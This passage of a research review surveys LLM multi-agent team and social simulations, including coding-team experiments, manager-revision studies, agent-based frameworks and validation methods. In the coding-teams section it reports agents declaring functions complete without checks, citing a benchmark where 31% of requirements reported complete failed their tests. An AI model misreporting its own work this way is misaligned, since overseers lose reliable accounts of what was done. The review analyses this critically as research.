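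### Assigned tasks and chosen tasks

Distributed-systems theory also predicts how central and decentralised teams will differ. A coordinator who assigns all the work needs one line of communication to each worker. If workers divide the tasks among themselves, every pair may need to talk, which means 10 pairs in a team of five and 45 in a team of ten. They may also duplicate or overwrite each other's work. But under a central plan, the other workers don't step in when one is slow.

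In their second experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues let the agents choose their own functions and compared them with the teams from the first.

| | Code assigns tasks | Agents choose tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Median speed-up over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Median number of failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Median gap between the slowest and the average agent in a round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

All three differences match the theory's predictions. Agents that chose their own tasks coped better with slow teammates, but they lost far more through conflicts, and the median team was slower than a single agent. In one run, three agents claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. Other agents rewrote files that a teammate had already finished.

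In one mixed task, 45% of the agents' replies were useless, including an idle agent's offer to "stand by and cheer them on". On serial tasks, teams with assigned work used 5.83 times as many tokens (the word fragments that LLMs read and write) as one agent, but worked only 1.13 times as fast. Part of this waste comes from the harness, which asked every agent for a reply in every round, even those with no work left. A harness that called an agent only when a task became available would probably use far fewer tokens, so the token figures apply to real teams only if their harness works the same way.

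The researchers repeated runs that hit the limit on rounds and excluded those that kept failing. Only teams that chose their own tasks needed repeats, 60 of them with GPT-5.2, so the comparison probably makes those teams look better than they were. Agents themselves reported when a function was complete, and nothing checked that it passed its tests. On *SWE-CoWork*, a benchmark for coding agents, 31% of the requirements that agents reported as complete failed their tests (Xuan, 2026). If that happened in this study, some of the measured speed came from unfinished work.

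The "central" team also had no manager. A short program sorted the functions by their dependencies and assigned them, whereas in TaskWeave's hierarchy LLM agents hand work to one another. An LLM manager could misjudge a dependency or overload a worker, but this experiment can't show how often that would happen.

The program could assign the work because the researchers had specified every function and dependency beforehand. Real software teams often have to find out what to build. In SWE-CoWork, an agent has to collect the requirements from workplace records and 26 simulated colleagues, each with limited knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Supplying all the requirements at the start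 raised the share of tests passed by about 16 percentage points for two of the models, but they completed no more assignments.

A plan made in advance may also be of little use if agents can't adjust it. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed teams in an online role-playing game, stopped them from sending messages and gave some teams a human-written plan. Teams with the plan completed 17.6% of their tasks, compared with 22.9% for teams without it. These percentages fit a test of about 35 tasks, so the difference is probably two tasks and could be chance. Messaging had a much larger effect, with teams that could send messages completing 54.3% of a 35-task subset without such a plan.

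### A manager that can reject work

Software for building LLM teams often includes a manager agent that can send a worker's output back for revision. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested whether this power helps. Teams made up of a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager wrote business reports on 43 gaming laptops, using Amazon product listings and customer reviews. For each laptop, a flat team and a hierarchical team each wrote one report. Both teams used the same model in a given role, drawn at random from a pool of five that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

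In the flat team, the manager passed work from one role to the next and could only comment on it. In the hierarchical team, the manager could reject any worker's output and order a revision, up to twice per report. Five LLM judges rated the reports from 1 to 5, and a script checked the technical specifications against the listing.

| Average per report | Flat team | Hierarchical team |
|---|---|---|
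| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Clarity of writing (1 to 5) | 4.45 | 4.36 |
| Accuracy of specifications (1 to 5) | 4.52 | 4.54 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.30 | 5.03 |
| Tokens used | 49,370 | 74,781 |
| Time taken | 210 seconds | 282 seconds |

The flat team's reports were slightly better and much cheaper. The difference in usefulness (p = 0.009) held up whichever judge the researchers left out. The difference in clarity (p = 0.030) did not hold up, and it came entirely from conciseness.

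The extra hedging appeared during revision. The hierarchical writer's first draft had about as many hedging words as the flat team's report on the same laptop. In the 31 runs where the writer revised, the second draft had 1.95 more per 1,000 words than the first. The typical revision kept 88% of the previous draft. Agachan and colleagues interpret this as the writer complying with the manager by softening its claims and adding qualifications, without rethinking the analysis. This evidence is stronger than the ratings because it comes from counting words, but the counts don't distinguish evasion from justified caution.

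It is less clear that readers would care. Two people compared the reports about 20 laptops without knowing which team had written them. Leaving out ties, they preferred the flat team's report 21 times out of 39, about what guessing would give, and they often disagreed with each other. Human behaviour still matters when the workers are LLMs, because people will read the reports and decide what to do with them. An LLM judge stands in for those readers, so its judgements need checking against theirs.

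The experiment also can't separate the effect of a manager's authority from the effect of revision, because the flat team had no manager to give orders and never revised its drafts. Testing a flat team whose writer chose whether to revise after reading the critic's comments would show whether being ordered to revise causes the harm. The managers also chose which drafts to send back, so the 0.14-point drop in clarity per revision may partly reflect weaker drafts getting more revisions.

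Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority helps when the manager can verify the work and hurts when it can only give an opinion. Their data support only the second claim. On a stricter version of the accuracy check, 85 of the 86 reports gave every listed specification correctly, so the managers had almost no factual errors to catch. They propose testing the first claim by having a failed check, rather than a manager's judgement, trigger the revision.

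Their result seems to conflict with the coding experiment, in which central assignment won. But the flat team didn't negotiate over who did what, since the order of the roles was fixed. In both experiments, the better team followed a division of labour that was settled before work began. Neither experiment tested an LLM manager that allocates tasks as they arise.

### What current agents can do together

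Current agents can complete many long tasks that require coordination, but not reliably. AgentWorld has 100 main tasks for teams of 3 to 20 agents with different skills, such as mining ore, smelting it and forging swords. Of the four main models that Shu and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Flash completed 52.0% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45.0%, GPT-5 Mini 36.0% and DeepSeek R1-70B 20.0%. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the results probably understate what agents can now do. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 frontier models on 56 simulated workdays, in which one agent works alongside 15 simulated colleagues. An agent solved a day only if it met every responsibility and took no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the models solved fewer than 20%.

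ORGWorld's agents are actual AI agents, but their colleagues stand in for people, so it matters again how closely those colleagues behave like humans. According to *CoworkerBench* (2026), the colleagues follow scripts that the designers wrote. An agent that works well with them could still struggle with people who misunderstand a request or forget to answer it.

### Organisations of people and agents

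*Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) simulates organisations of people and AI agents without calling an LLM. Each worker or workflow has a fixed probability of making an error, and formulas determine the decisions. Simulations in this field usually do the reverse, using LLM agents to represent people.

In Wang's first study, a team chooses among three workflows for handling two equally common kinds of task. The standard workflow gets 20% of both kinds wrong and the broad one gets 16% wrong. The specialised workflow gets only 8% of the first kind wrong but 46% of the second, an average of 27%. In each of 48 rounds, the team checks a sample of outputs from every workflow and uses the one with the lowest estimated error rate for the next 4,096 tasks. For each kind of task, the estimate is

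(1 + errors found) / (2 + outputs checked)

and the team averages the two estimates.

A correct task is worth 1 unit, an error costs 3, producing an output costs 0.02, and checking costs about 0.018 per task. The broad workflow is therefore worth 1 − 3 × 0.16 − 0.02 − 0.018, or about 0.482 per task, and a team that always chose it would do as well as possible.

Wang compared teams that forgot their evidence after each round with teams that kept all of it. When the team checked both kinds of task equally, keeping the evidence raised net value per task from 0.452 to 0.480. A team that starts afresh does worse because it has only 114 checked outputs per workflow. With so few, chance typically shifts the gap between two estimated error rates by about 5 percentage points, more than the 4 points that separate the broad workflow from the standard one. Such a team would choose the wrong workflow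 in roughly one round out of five. Keeping the evidence makes that mistake rare after many rounds.

Retained evidence became a disadvantage when conditions changed. In another version, the specialised workflow became the best choice because its error rate fell to 8% on both kinds of task before round 25.

| What the team remembers | Net value per task, all 48 rounds | Net value per task, last eight rounds |
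|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier rounds | 0.583 | 0.712 |
| The previous eight rounds | 0.576 | 0.722 |
| Everything | 0.480 | 0.483 |

The team that remembered everything was still using the broad workflow at the end. After 24 rounds at 27% errors, the specialised workflow would need about 33 rounds at 8% to bring its overall average below 16%, but only 24 remained. With an eight-round memory, the switch takes about six rounds.

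These results show that how long a company should keep its records depends on how close the alternatives are, how much checking the company can do, and how often the best option changes. They don't show how long a real company should keep its records, because Wang chose the error rates and costs. In a company that uses AI agents, the best option may change each time the company replaces the underlying model, and its old records then describe agents it no longer uses.

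Wang also included a control that many LLM simulations lack. With an eight-round memory, teams that periodically reconsidered how they checked work seemed to gain 0.0061 per task over teams that kept one method. But reconsidering also produced extra checked outputs at useful times. When Wang gave the same extra outputs to teams that kept their method, the advantage shrank to 0.0019, with an interval that included zero.

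The second study concerns reviewers who copy the answer they are reviewing. An agent proposes an answer and three agents review it, each correct 90% of the time when judging alone. On one task in ten, all four share the same judgement, right or wrong. If reviewers never copy the proposal, all four agree on 69.1% of tasks and the majority is wrong on 3.52%. If each reviewer copies it with probability 0.8, all four agree on 91.2% of tasks, but the majority is wrong on 9.64%. A manager who took agreement as a sign of quality would think the team had improved. Hiding the proposal until the reviewers have voted brings the error rate back to 3.52%.

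Blind voting can't help when agents make the same mistakes for other reasons, such as running on the same model. In Wang's extreme case, all agents share every error, so a panel of any size is wrong 10% of the time. People in this example are wrong 20% of the time, but their errors are independent. The best arrangement within the budget has a person propose an answer, an agent review it blind and a second person decide if they disagree. The proposer and the agent are both wrong on 2% of tasks. They disagree on 26%, and the second person gets a fifth of those wrong, which adds 5.2%. The total error rate is 7.2%, compared with 10% for any number of identical agents.

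To choose between these arrangements, a company would need to know how often its own agents copy and how often they share errors. Voting records may not reveal this, because Wang found a case in which copying and shared errors produce the same pattern of votes. The company could find out by comparing agents' private judgements with those they give after seeing a proposal. In all six of Wang's test environments, making such comparisons throughout produced a lower error rate than a fixed panel of one proposer and three blind reviewers. In five of the six, however, the comparisons cost more than the reduction in errors was worth.

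## General-purpose frameworks: Shachi, ABSClaw and AgentTorch

Wang could compare many ways of running an organisation because they all used the same code and differed only in the rule under test. Researchers who use LLM agents can rarely do this, because most teams write their own software. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave conflicting results in two versions of the beer game, but the versions differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. It would also be hard to put a TaskWeave employee into VirT-Lab's collapsed building to see whether its memory worked better, because the two programs describe situations to agents and process their replies differently.

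A general-purpose framework supplies the parts that simulations have in common, so researchers can change one part at a time. Shachi standardises the agent and its connection to the environment, ABSClaw standardises the operations that change the simulated world, and AgentTorch standardises how a few LLM replies are used for a large population.

### Shachi's four parts

Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagining Agent-Based Modeling with Large Language Model Agents via Shachi*, build every agent from the same four parts:

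- the LLM, which generates the agent's decisions
- configuration, which holds what stays fixed, such as a role or personality
- memory, which holds what the agent has experienced
- tools, which are functions the agent can call, such as a news search

The environment is a separate program. At each step it sends every agent an observation, collects their actions and updates the world. An agent can call a tool and get an answer within the same step. Agents never contact each other directly. Each message names a sender and a receiver, and the environment delivers it. The environment can also restrict who may message whom, which would be one way to rebuild TaskWeave's delegation graph.

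One of the tasks is StockAgent, a simulated market in which 50 agents trade shares in a chemical company and a technology company. At the start of a trading session, the environment sends each agent the latest prices, a tool for reading the previous day's forum posts, and the format for its reply. The agent's code combines these with the agent's investment style, such as conservative, and its last three memories to make a prompt. If the LLM calls the forum tool, the code fetches the posts and calls the LLM again. When the LLM replies without calling a tool, its reply becomes the action, such as an order to sell 20 shares. A second LLM call can convert the reply into structured data, because requiring a strict format from the start can make the reasoning worse. The environment then processes the agents' orders and moves to the next session.

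### What Shachi reproduced

Kuroki and colleagues rebuilt eight earlier studies from these parts. They measured the average difference between their results and the original ones, and compared it with the difference for a simpler baseline agent. Results for four of the eight are below. The units differ between studies, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Study | What it tests | Error, Shachi | Error, baseline |
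|---|---|---|---|
| PsychoBench | Answers to personality questionnaires | 0.80 | 1.96 |
| CoMPosT | Whether simulated people are caricatures | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| CognitiveBiases | 30 biases in decision-making | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| EmotionBench | Emotional reactions to situations | 3.37 | 13.82 |

The baseline for at least three of these studies picked answers at random, so it is easy to beat. The StockAgent baseline, an agent without memory or tools, is a more informative comparison. Kuroki and colleagues also ran equivalence tests to check whether two sets of results differ by less than a chosen margin. These results measure only how closely Shachi reproduces earlier simulations, so they don't show how well those simulations represent people.

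Kuroki and colleagues also tried one replication across frameworks, running an empathy questionnaire in both Shachi and EDSL, another toolkit for LLM agents. GPT-4o-mini scored above the human average in both. They did not replicate the tasks with several agents because that would have taken considerably more engineering. The questionnaire result is encouraging, but it involved no interaction between agents, which can amplify small differences between programs.

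### Moving agents between tasks

A standard interface lets researchers run an agent built for one task on a different task. The table arranges four such agents by their parts. Each score is relative to that of the agent built for the task.

| Agent's parts besides the LLM | Analogy puzzles | Stock market | Auction | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Memory | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
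| Memory, configuration | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Memory, configuration, tools | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The auction shows the value of memory most clearly. An agent with no extra parts scored 38% lower than the agent built for the auction, while an agent with memory alone scored only 8% lower. The agents also differed in other ways, such as how much they could remember, so the comparison is not a clean ablation.

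The stock market figures measure how much prices moved, not how well the agents traded, so 1.08 does not mean the simplest agent did better. The conversation figures are odd because the agent without memory did as well as the others. Kuroki and colleagues suggest that the LLM's context window may have been enough, but in Shachi the environment sends only the latest message, so an agent without memory would not have had the earlier ones. It seems more likely that the scores barely depend on following the conversation, which would be a fault in the test.

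Shachi also lets a researcher change the underlying model by editing one line. In a simulated economy of 100 agents over 240 months, every model reproduced two textbook relationships, one between inflation and unemployment and the other between unemployment and output. But GPT-4.1 Nano consistently produced higher unemployment, and GPT-4.1 produced much stronger growth.

### A test against a real market

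Kuroki and colleagues used StockAgent to simulate the US tariff announcement of April 2025. They ran four versions, each adding information to the one before, and recorded the ratio of buy orders to sell orders.

| What agents had | Chemical stock | Technology stock |
|---|---|---|
| No news | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| A headline about the coming tariffs | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Also a summary of research on tariffs | 0.62 | 0.59 |
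| Also a tool that fetched daily news | 0.44 | 0.55 |

In the real market, three comparable chemical stocks fell by 16% to 21% and three technology stocks by 7% to 16%. Kuroki and colleagues conclude that the simulation matched reality only in the last version, where agents favoured the technology stock. With two stocks, however, a random choice would be right half the time. The conclusion also depends on the measure, since demand for the chemical stock fell further in all three versions with news than in the one without. Even with only a headline, it dropped by 0.48, against 0.28 without news.

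The research summary also had a strange effect, making agents keener to buy even though they read in it that earlier tariff announcements had cut US stock prices by 11.5%. Kuroki and colleagues compare these agents to economically literate people who wait before acting, but it is hard to see why reading about losses would calm them.

### ABSClaw: a fixed vocabulary for changing the world

A researcher who uses Shachi still has to write the environment, whereas ABSClaw writes the whole simulation from a plain-language request. In *ABSClaw*, He, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that other systems of this kind often let an LLM write free-form code, so coding errors and incidental choices affect the results. ABSClaw's LLM has to build the simulation from 26 "atomic operations", such as creating an agent, changing an attribute, transferring a resource, sending a message or scheduling an event.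 Each operation logs its effect.

The resulting program has four functions. Suppose a user asks for a simulation of a support team that shares out customer requests.

1. `setup` creates the agents and the first requests.
2. `act` runs an agent's turn. It might look up the open requests, ask the LLM which one to take, and record the choice.
3. `tick` updates the world between rounds, for example by adding new requests.
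4. `should_terminate` decides when to stop.

In ABSClaw, only the `llm_decide` operation calls the LLM for a decision during the run. A researcher can therefore find every such point, and can trace in the log how each request reached the agent who handled it. If one agent received most of the work, the log would help show whether others had declined requests or whether that agent always chose first. The order of turns is visible, but ABSClaw does not set it, because the LLM writes the loops and conditions around the operations.

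He and colleagues also let ABSClaw use data in place of invented details. It can draw its characters from censuses and the World Values Survey, its places from OpenStreetMap and weather records, and its relationships from published network data. The LLM that writes the code receives only a short description of the data. A separate step selects the records, and it always selects the same ones for the same data and settings.

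### What ABSClaw's scores measure

He and colleagues compiled 193 simulation tasks and scored each result out of 200. Half the score was for validity, such as whether the program ran and met the task's constraints. An LLM judge gave the other half for accuracy, code quality and plausibility. With GPT-5.5 writing the simulations, ABSClaw scored 168.6, while the SOCIA-EVO and OneSim systems each scored about 149. He and colleagues then had five models write simulations both with the atomic operations and with free-form code.

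| Model writing the simulation | Atomic operations | Free-form code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 168.6 | 137.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 164.3 | 135.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 155.9 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 145.2 | 103.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 142.7 | 69.9 |

The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 67.5 points to 25.9. Some of the gain came from more programs working, since 96.5% of ABSClaw's runs produced a score, compared with 76.5% of free-form code runs.

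The operations helped most when the request was vague. On 63 tasks described in 20 words or fewer, Haiku scored 140 with them and 22 without. He et al. think the operations supply structure that the request leaves out. This is useful, but it means ABSClaw makes some modelling decisions for its users. If many researchers rely on the same defaults, their studies may agree because of those defaults.

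A smaller gap in scores also doesn't mean that the simulations behave alike, since two programs could both score 160 and still predict different outcomes. Giving the same request to all five models and comparing the simulated outcomes would test this directly.

He and colleagues tested the real data more strictly by simulating three actual events, each once with the real data and again with part of it scrambled or averaged out.

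| Event | Change in the control | Error, control | Error, real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party votes in the 2026 Scottish election | Characters moved to random constituencies | 16.90 points | 9.05 points |
| Traffic flow at 24 Finnish sites in Storm Valtteri | Every site given the same pooled conditions | 37.14 points | 33.05 points |
| Spread of news about the Higgs boson | Connections between people randomised | 0.234 | 0.169 |

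The election control is well designed because it used the same characters and changed only where they lived. The election also took place after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the result could not have been in their training data. These tests show that real data improve an LLM simulation, but not that the simulation is more accurate than a simple forecast, such as each constituency's previous result. None of the three events involves dividing up work.

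### AgentTorch: one reply for many agents

LLM calls are still costly in both frameworks. Shachi runs its calls in parallel, so a StockAgent cycle took 9 minutes with 500 agents, compared with 8 minutes with 50. But the larger run needed about ten times as many calls, and increasing calls at that rate would make simulating a city impractical.

In *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024) simulated all 8.4 million residents of New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic. They used AgentTorch, a framework for running very large agent-based models on ordinary graphics processors, and extended it with "LLM archetypes". An archetype is a group of agents who would receive the same prompt. The prompt gave an agent's age, gender, income and location, along with recent case numbers, how long the pandemic had lasted and any stimulus payment. It asked whether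 the agent would work or stay at home.

The framework asks the LLM the question several times for each archetype and uses the share of "yes" replies as a probability. If an archetype contains 90,000 people and the LLM answers yes, yes and no, each person has a two-thirds chance of going to work, so about 60,000 do. One weekly decision for the whole city took 400 queries, or one for every 21,000 residents.

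Chopra and colleagues compared three kinds of agent by how well they forecast unemployment and infections. Each LLM version could make 300 queries per step.

| Agents | Number simulated | Squared error, unemployment | Squared error, infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypes | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
| Coded rules | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| One LLM query per agent | 300 | 57.0 | 4,312 |

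Archetypes did best, and took 95% less time than individual queries. The coded rules also beat the individual LLM agents, which suggests that simulating the whole population mattered more than giving each agent its own reply. The comparison tested how best to use 300 queries, so it does not show that archetypes would beat 8.4 million individual LLM agents.

### The variety that archetypes lose

With three replies, an archetype's probability can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If all three replies are the same, everyone in the group does the same thing. This could happen often, because LLM replies tend to vary less than people's, as in the stock-ordering experiments. With GPT-3.5, using more replies improved the match with real employment data.

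More replies would not give agents individual histories. Each agent draws its decision afresh at every step, so a group can have the right share of people at home each week without anyone being consistently cautious. Agents in an archetype also cannot remember personal events, such as a relative's illness or an argument with a boss, because they share the same prompt.

*APS* (2026) describes a method that limits the resulting errors. It queries the LLM for a set of representative agents, and separately for some agents who resemble nobody else. It also queries a few extra agents to check its estimates for everyone else and correct them. He and colleagues added APS to ABSClaw and ran 13 simulations of 0.5 to 5 million agents each. These scored as well as the smaller simulations on the same 200-point scale, but that scale does not measure how much variety was lost.

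Archetypes suit crowds better than teams. The 15 employees in TaskWeave each have their own role and history, so each would need a separate archetype and the number of LLM calls would not fall. The GPT-4o ants, by contrast, could share replies. If their prompt mentioned only whether there was food on the spot, rather than how much, the four pheromone readings, three nest-scent directions and three yes-or-no facts would allow at most 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 different prompts. The researchers could then have stored 96 replies instead of making 10,000 calls per run. However, a table of stored replies is a coded rule, which raises the question of why an LLM should make the decision at all.

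### How much to leave to the LLM

Modellers have answered this question in very different ways.

| Simulation | What the LLM decides | What code decides |
|---|---|---|
| Smallville | Plans, conversations, movements and some effects on objects | Map, routes and which memories to retrieve |
| StockAgent in Shachi | Trades, loans and forum posts | How orders change prices |
| New York in AgentTorch | How likely each group is to work or isolate | Infection, unemployment and each person's draw |
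| The market for AI models | Monthly budgets, funding and regulation | Product quality, test scores, customers and media |

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), in the last row, simulates six companies that develop AI models and compete for customers over 40 monthly rounds. LLM agents play each company's strategy team, dividing its budget between research, safety and product development. Other LLM agents play funders and a regulator. Code runs everything else and keeps information such as each product's true quality out of the agents' prompts.

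Dave and colleagues used the simulation to study benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI companies compete. They asked whether keeping a test's questions and scoring weights secret would bring its scores closer to what customers experience. Each product has a level for six abilities, and a test score is a weighted sum of these levels. Suppose a product has 0.5 for knowledge and 0.8 for reasoning. A medical test that weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35 gives it 0.605. If the secret version weights them equally, the score rises to 0.65, although customers get the same product. (These levels are illustrative.)

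Secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on 10 of the 13 tests and widened it on the other three, including the medical one. To test whether the LLM mattered, Dave and colleagues replaced it with coded planners and reran the simulation. The gap changed in the same direction in both versions on 12 of the 13 tests. In the coded version, the scoring formula accounted for 93% to 96% of the change. The finding therefore depends mostly on the formula and the weights the researchers chose, and hardly at all on an LLM's strategic reasoning.

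This is a strong argument for using rules wherever a modeller can write them. Rules take little compute, so modellers can run them many times. Dave and colleagues ran 50 simulations per condition with coded planners but only 10 with their main LLM. Anyone can inspect a rule, and it doesn't change when a company updates its model. Kuroki and colleagues attribute some of the differences in their CoMPosT reproduction to such updates. Ye and colleagues warn that small choices about LLM agents and memory can grow into large group-level differences.

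The case for giving agents more freedom is that fixed rules only combine actions the designer listed, even when they produce surprising patterns, as Schelling's did. A company's strategy team reacts to incident reports and news of regulation, which a designer would have to reduce to numbers before a formula could use them. LLM agents can respond to the text itself, and they sometimes behave in ways their instructions didn't call for. In the search for gems, for example, agents without special instructions explored more when others were risk-seeking.

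Giving LLM planners more freedom can also change a simulation's result. In a small comparison by Dave and colleagues, conflicts of interest in the organisations that run the tests had opposite effects on market concentration with LLM planners and with coded ones. Neither version is clearly right, and only data from a real market could settle the question. But a modeller who had built only one version would not have known that the result depended on the type of planner. The safest approach is therefore to write a coded version of each decision first, even a crude one, and then hand decisions over to the LLM one at a time.

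## Checking simulations against reality

Comparing an LLM's decisions with a coded rule shows whether the LLM makes a difference, but not whether either version behaves like the people or firms it represents. Checking that requires a comparison with evidence from outside the simulation, and the studies described so far used very different comparisons.

| Simulation | Compared with | Measure | Result | Underlying model | Runs or trials |
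|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | Crowdworkers writing in character | Believability rating | 29.89 against 22.95 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 |
| Ant colony | NetLogo's coded ants | Food collected | About 85 units each | GPT-4o | 5 per colony |
| CareerAgent | Nothing outside the simulation | Effects of competence | Less stress, slightly less work completed | Not named | 1 for each of 36 settings |
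| TaskWeave | The company's own plans and one expert's ideal workload | Share of monthly items eventually completed | Up to 92.7% | Six, including GPT-4o-mini | Variation between runs not reported |
| Village | The researchers' own propositions | Lock-in score | 0.972 and 0.985 | DeepSeek-V3 | 5 per condition |
| Robots choosing goals | Coded rules | Steps until all arrive | 13.74 to 17.36, against 16.11 for the greedy rule | Seven small open models | 5 on each of 100 maps |
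| VirT-Lab | Human rescue teams | Ratings of teamwork | Lower on all six measures | GPT-4o-mini | 20 missions |
| Beer game (Jiang and colleagues) | People at two universities | Median order variance, no sharing | 12.3 to 23.1, against 20.5 and 30.9 | Two DeepSeek and two GPT models | 32 games per version |
| Nine operations experiments (Zhang and colleagues) | Human participants | Effects reproduced | 54 of 99 | 11 models | 11 groups per condition in the beer game |
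| Search for gems | 350 people | Groups that found the diamond after seeing the ruby | 3% against 46% | GPT-4 | 500 rounds |
| Coding teams | Amdahl's limit | Mean speed-up on parallel tasks | 2.19, below the limit | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Teams of 1 to 5 on each task set |

In four of the eleven rows (VirT-Lab, the beer game, the nine experiments and the search for gems), researchers compared agents with people doing the same or a similar task. The coding teams need no human comparison because their agents represent only themselves. Of these four, the beer game and the gem search give players fixed jobs, and VirT-Lab's comparisons cover ratings and messages, not actions. None of the researchers compared who did which work in the simulation with a record of who did which work in a real group. He and colleagues compared a simulated election with actual votes, and Chopra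 and colleagues compared a simulated New York with real unemployment and infection figures, but neither simulation was about dividing up work.

The results also depend on the measure. The table gives the measure on which GPT-4 did worst in the gem search. Its groups came within three percentage points of human groups on earnings.

### How researchers usually validate

Weak comparisons are common in the wider field too. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed how researchers had checked simulations in which LLM agents represent people. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, on 27 March 2025, found 209 papers, and added others from the reference lists of the relevant ones. They kept the 35 studies that had several interacting LLM agents and explicitly aimed to simulate human social behaviour, after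 excluding those about completing tasks and those presenting only a software framework, such as AutoGen.

Of these, 22 relied mainly on subjective assessment, and 15 used nothing else. The most familiar kind of subjective assessment is to have people or an LLM judge whether the agents seem believable. Larooij and Törnberg also count looser arguments that a simulation resembles a well-known social pattern, such as an echo chamber, so the 22 include a little more than believability tests. When researchers compared simulated text with human text statistically, the two often differed much more than believability tests suggested. LLM agents wrote longer, more polite text.

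Larooij and Törnberg judged the studies by three requirements. The check should address the mechanism or outcome being modelled, the evidence should come from people, and the result should hold over several runs. For example, a researcher who simulates how a feed algorithm affects what people share should compare the agents' sharing behaviour with people's, since showing that the agents' posts read like real ones adds little. VirT-Lab meets the second requirement and has 20 runs, but its survey answers do poorly on the first.

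Most of the 35 studies relied on a single run. Cost is one reason, and Larooij and Törnberg worked through an example. If 100 agents each have 10 interactions in each of 100 steps, a run takes 100,000 LLM calls. With 100 tokens in and 100 out per call, it cost $5 with GPT-4.1 nano at June 2025 prices and $100 with GPT-4.1. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats, takes 1,000 runs. That comes to $5,000 with the small model and $100,000 with the larger one. (The review gives half a million dollars for the larger model, which seems to be a slip.)

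One person classified all the studies, and nobody checked the classifications independently. The sample also leans toward social media and conversation, and Smallville is the only simulation in the table above that is among the 35, so the review's proportions may not hold for simulations of work.

### The right pattern from the wrong mechanism

Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) argue in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* that reproducing a measured pattern doesn't show that a simulation produces it the way the real system does. They quote the philosopher Carl Craver, who pointed out that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply, but most people don't multiply that way.

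A simulation can help with prediction even if its causes differ from the real ones, just as a barometer helps forecast rain without causing it. But moving the barometer's needle doesn't change the weather, and a manager who uses a simulation to choose a new way of assigning work is trying to change the outcome. For that, the simulated causes need to match the real ones.

Zhao and colleagues sort simulations by how much the modeller has committed to. Their running example is a simulated social network.

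- **Level 0:** LLM agents post and reply freely, and the researchers have no particular pattern in mind.
- **Level 1:** The researchers define polarisation precisely, for instance as a clustering of sentiment scores, and the agents produce it.
- **Level 2:** The researchers propose a cause, such as a feed that promotes popular posts, and state which part of the simulation represents which part of the real network.
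- **Level 3:** They add evidence. They might take the agents' starting opinions from a survey and show that weakening the feed's effect reduces polarisation, as earlier studies of real networks found.

Each level adds a claim that could be wrong. CareerAgent's finding about central members falls short of Level 3 because the paper has no evidence for choosing between the rival explanations. The scale is less helpful at the top because any relevant evidence, from one weak ablation to years of company records, is enough for Level 3. Zhao and colleagues accept that Level 3 needs finer distinctions.

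They also found that researchers often validate the agent and then write as if they had validated the simulation. In a traditional model, a working agent is only a starting point, because one that doesn't work is a programming error. LLM agents are new enough that researchers spend much of their effort showing that the agents remember facts and stay in character. Smallville's interviews, for example, tested the agents and not the town.

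### Several models, one pattern

It is easy to build models that agree on one pattern and differ in everything else. The ants from the start of the report provide an example. Ten ants face a task with a stimulus of 5, and an observer counts how many start work. Three made-up colonies give the same count:

- **Two thresholds:** Five ants have a threshold of 5 and the other five have a threshold of 10, so their chances of starting are 0.5 and 0.2.
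- **One threshold:** All ten ants have a threshold of about 6.8, which gives each a chance of 0.35.
- **A foreman:** One extra ant sends three workers and then four, alternately, and rotates the job among all ten.

| Pattern | Two thresholds | One threshold | Foreman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants starting work, on average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Share of the work done by the five busiest ants | 71% | 50% | 50% |
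| Ants starting work just after the five busiest are removed | 1 | 1.75 | 3.5 |

The average count can't distinguish the three colonies. The share of work distinguishes the colony with two thresholds from the other two, but can't tell those two apart. The removal experiment distinguishes all three.

Pattern-oriented modelling, which Volker Grimm and other ecologists developed, turns this into a method. The modeller lists several patterns observed in the real system, preferably at different levels, such as individual behaviour, group totals and changes over time, then builds competing versions of the model and rejects those that fail to reproduce the patterns together. Each pattern may be weak alone, because a wrong model can match one by luck or by tuning, but it is much less likely to match five different ones. Ulrich and colleagues' study of real ants used a similar approach, and the simple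 threshold model failed once they compared it with several kinds of colony. Checking a second pattern was just as useful in the search for gems, where GPT-4 matched people's earnings but not their exploration.

LLM agents make the method harder to apply. A modeller can run a coded model thousands of times and discard every version that fails, but this is expensive when each decision requires an LLM call. The modeller also has to exclude any pattern that guided the wording of the prompt, as in the ant simulation, or that may appear in the LLM's training data. The safest patterns to test against are therefore unpublished, such as those in a company's internal records.

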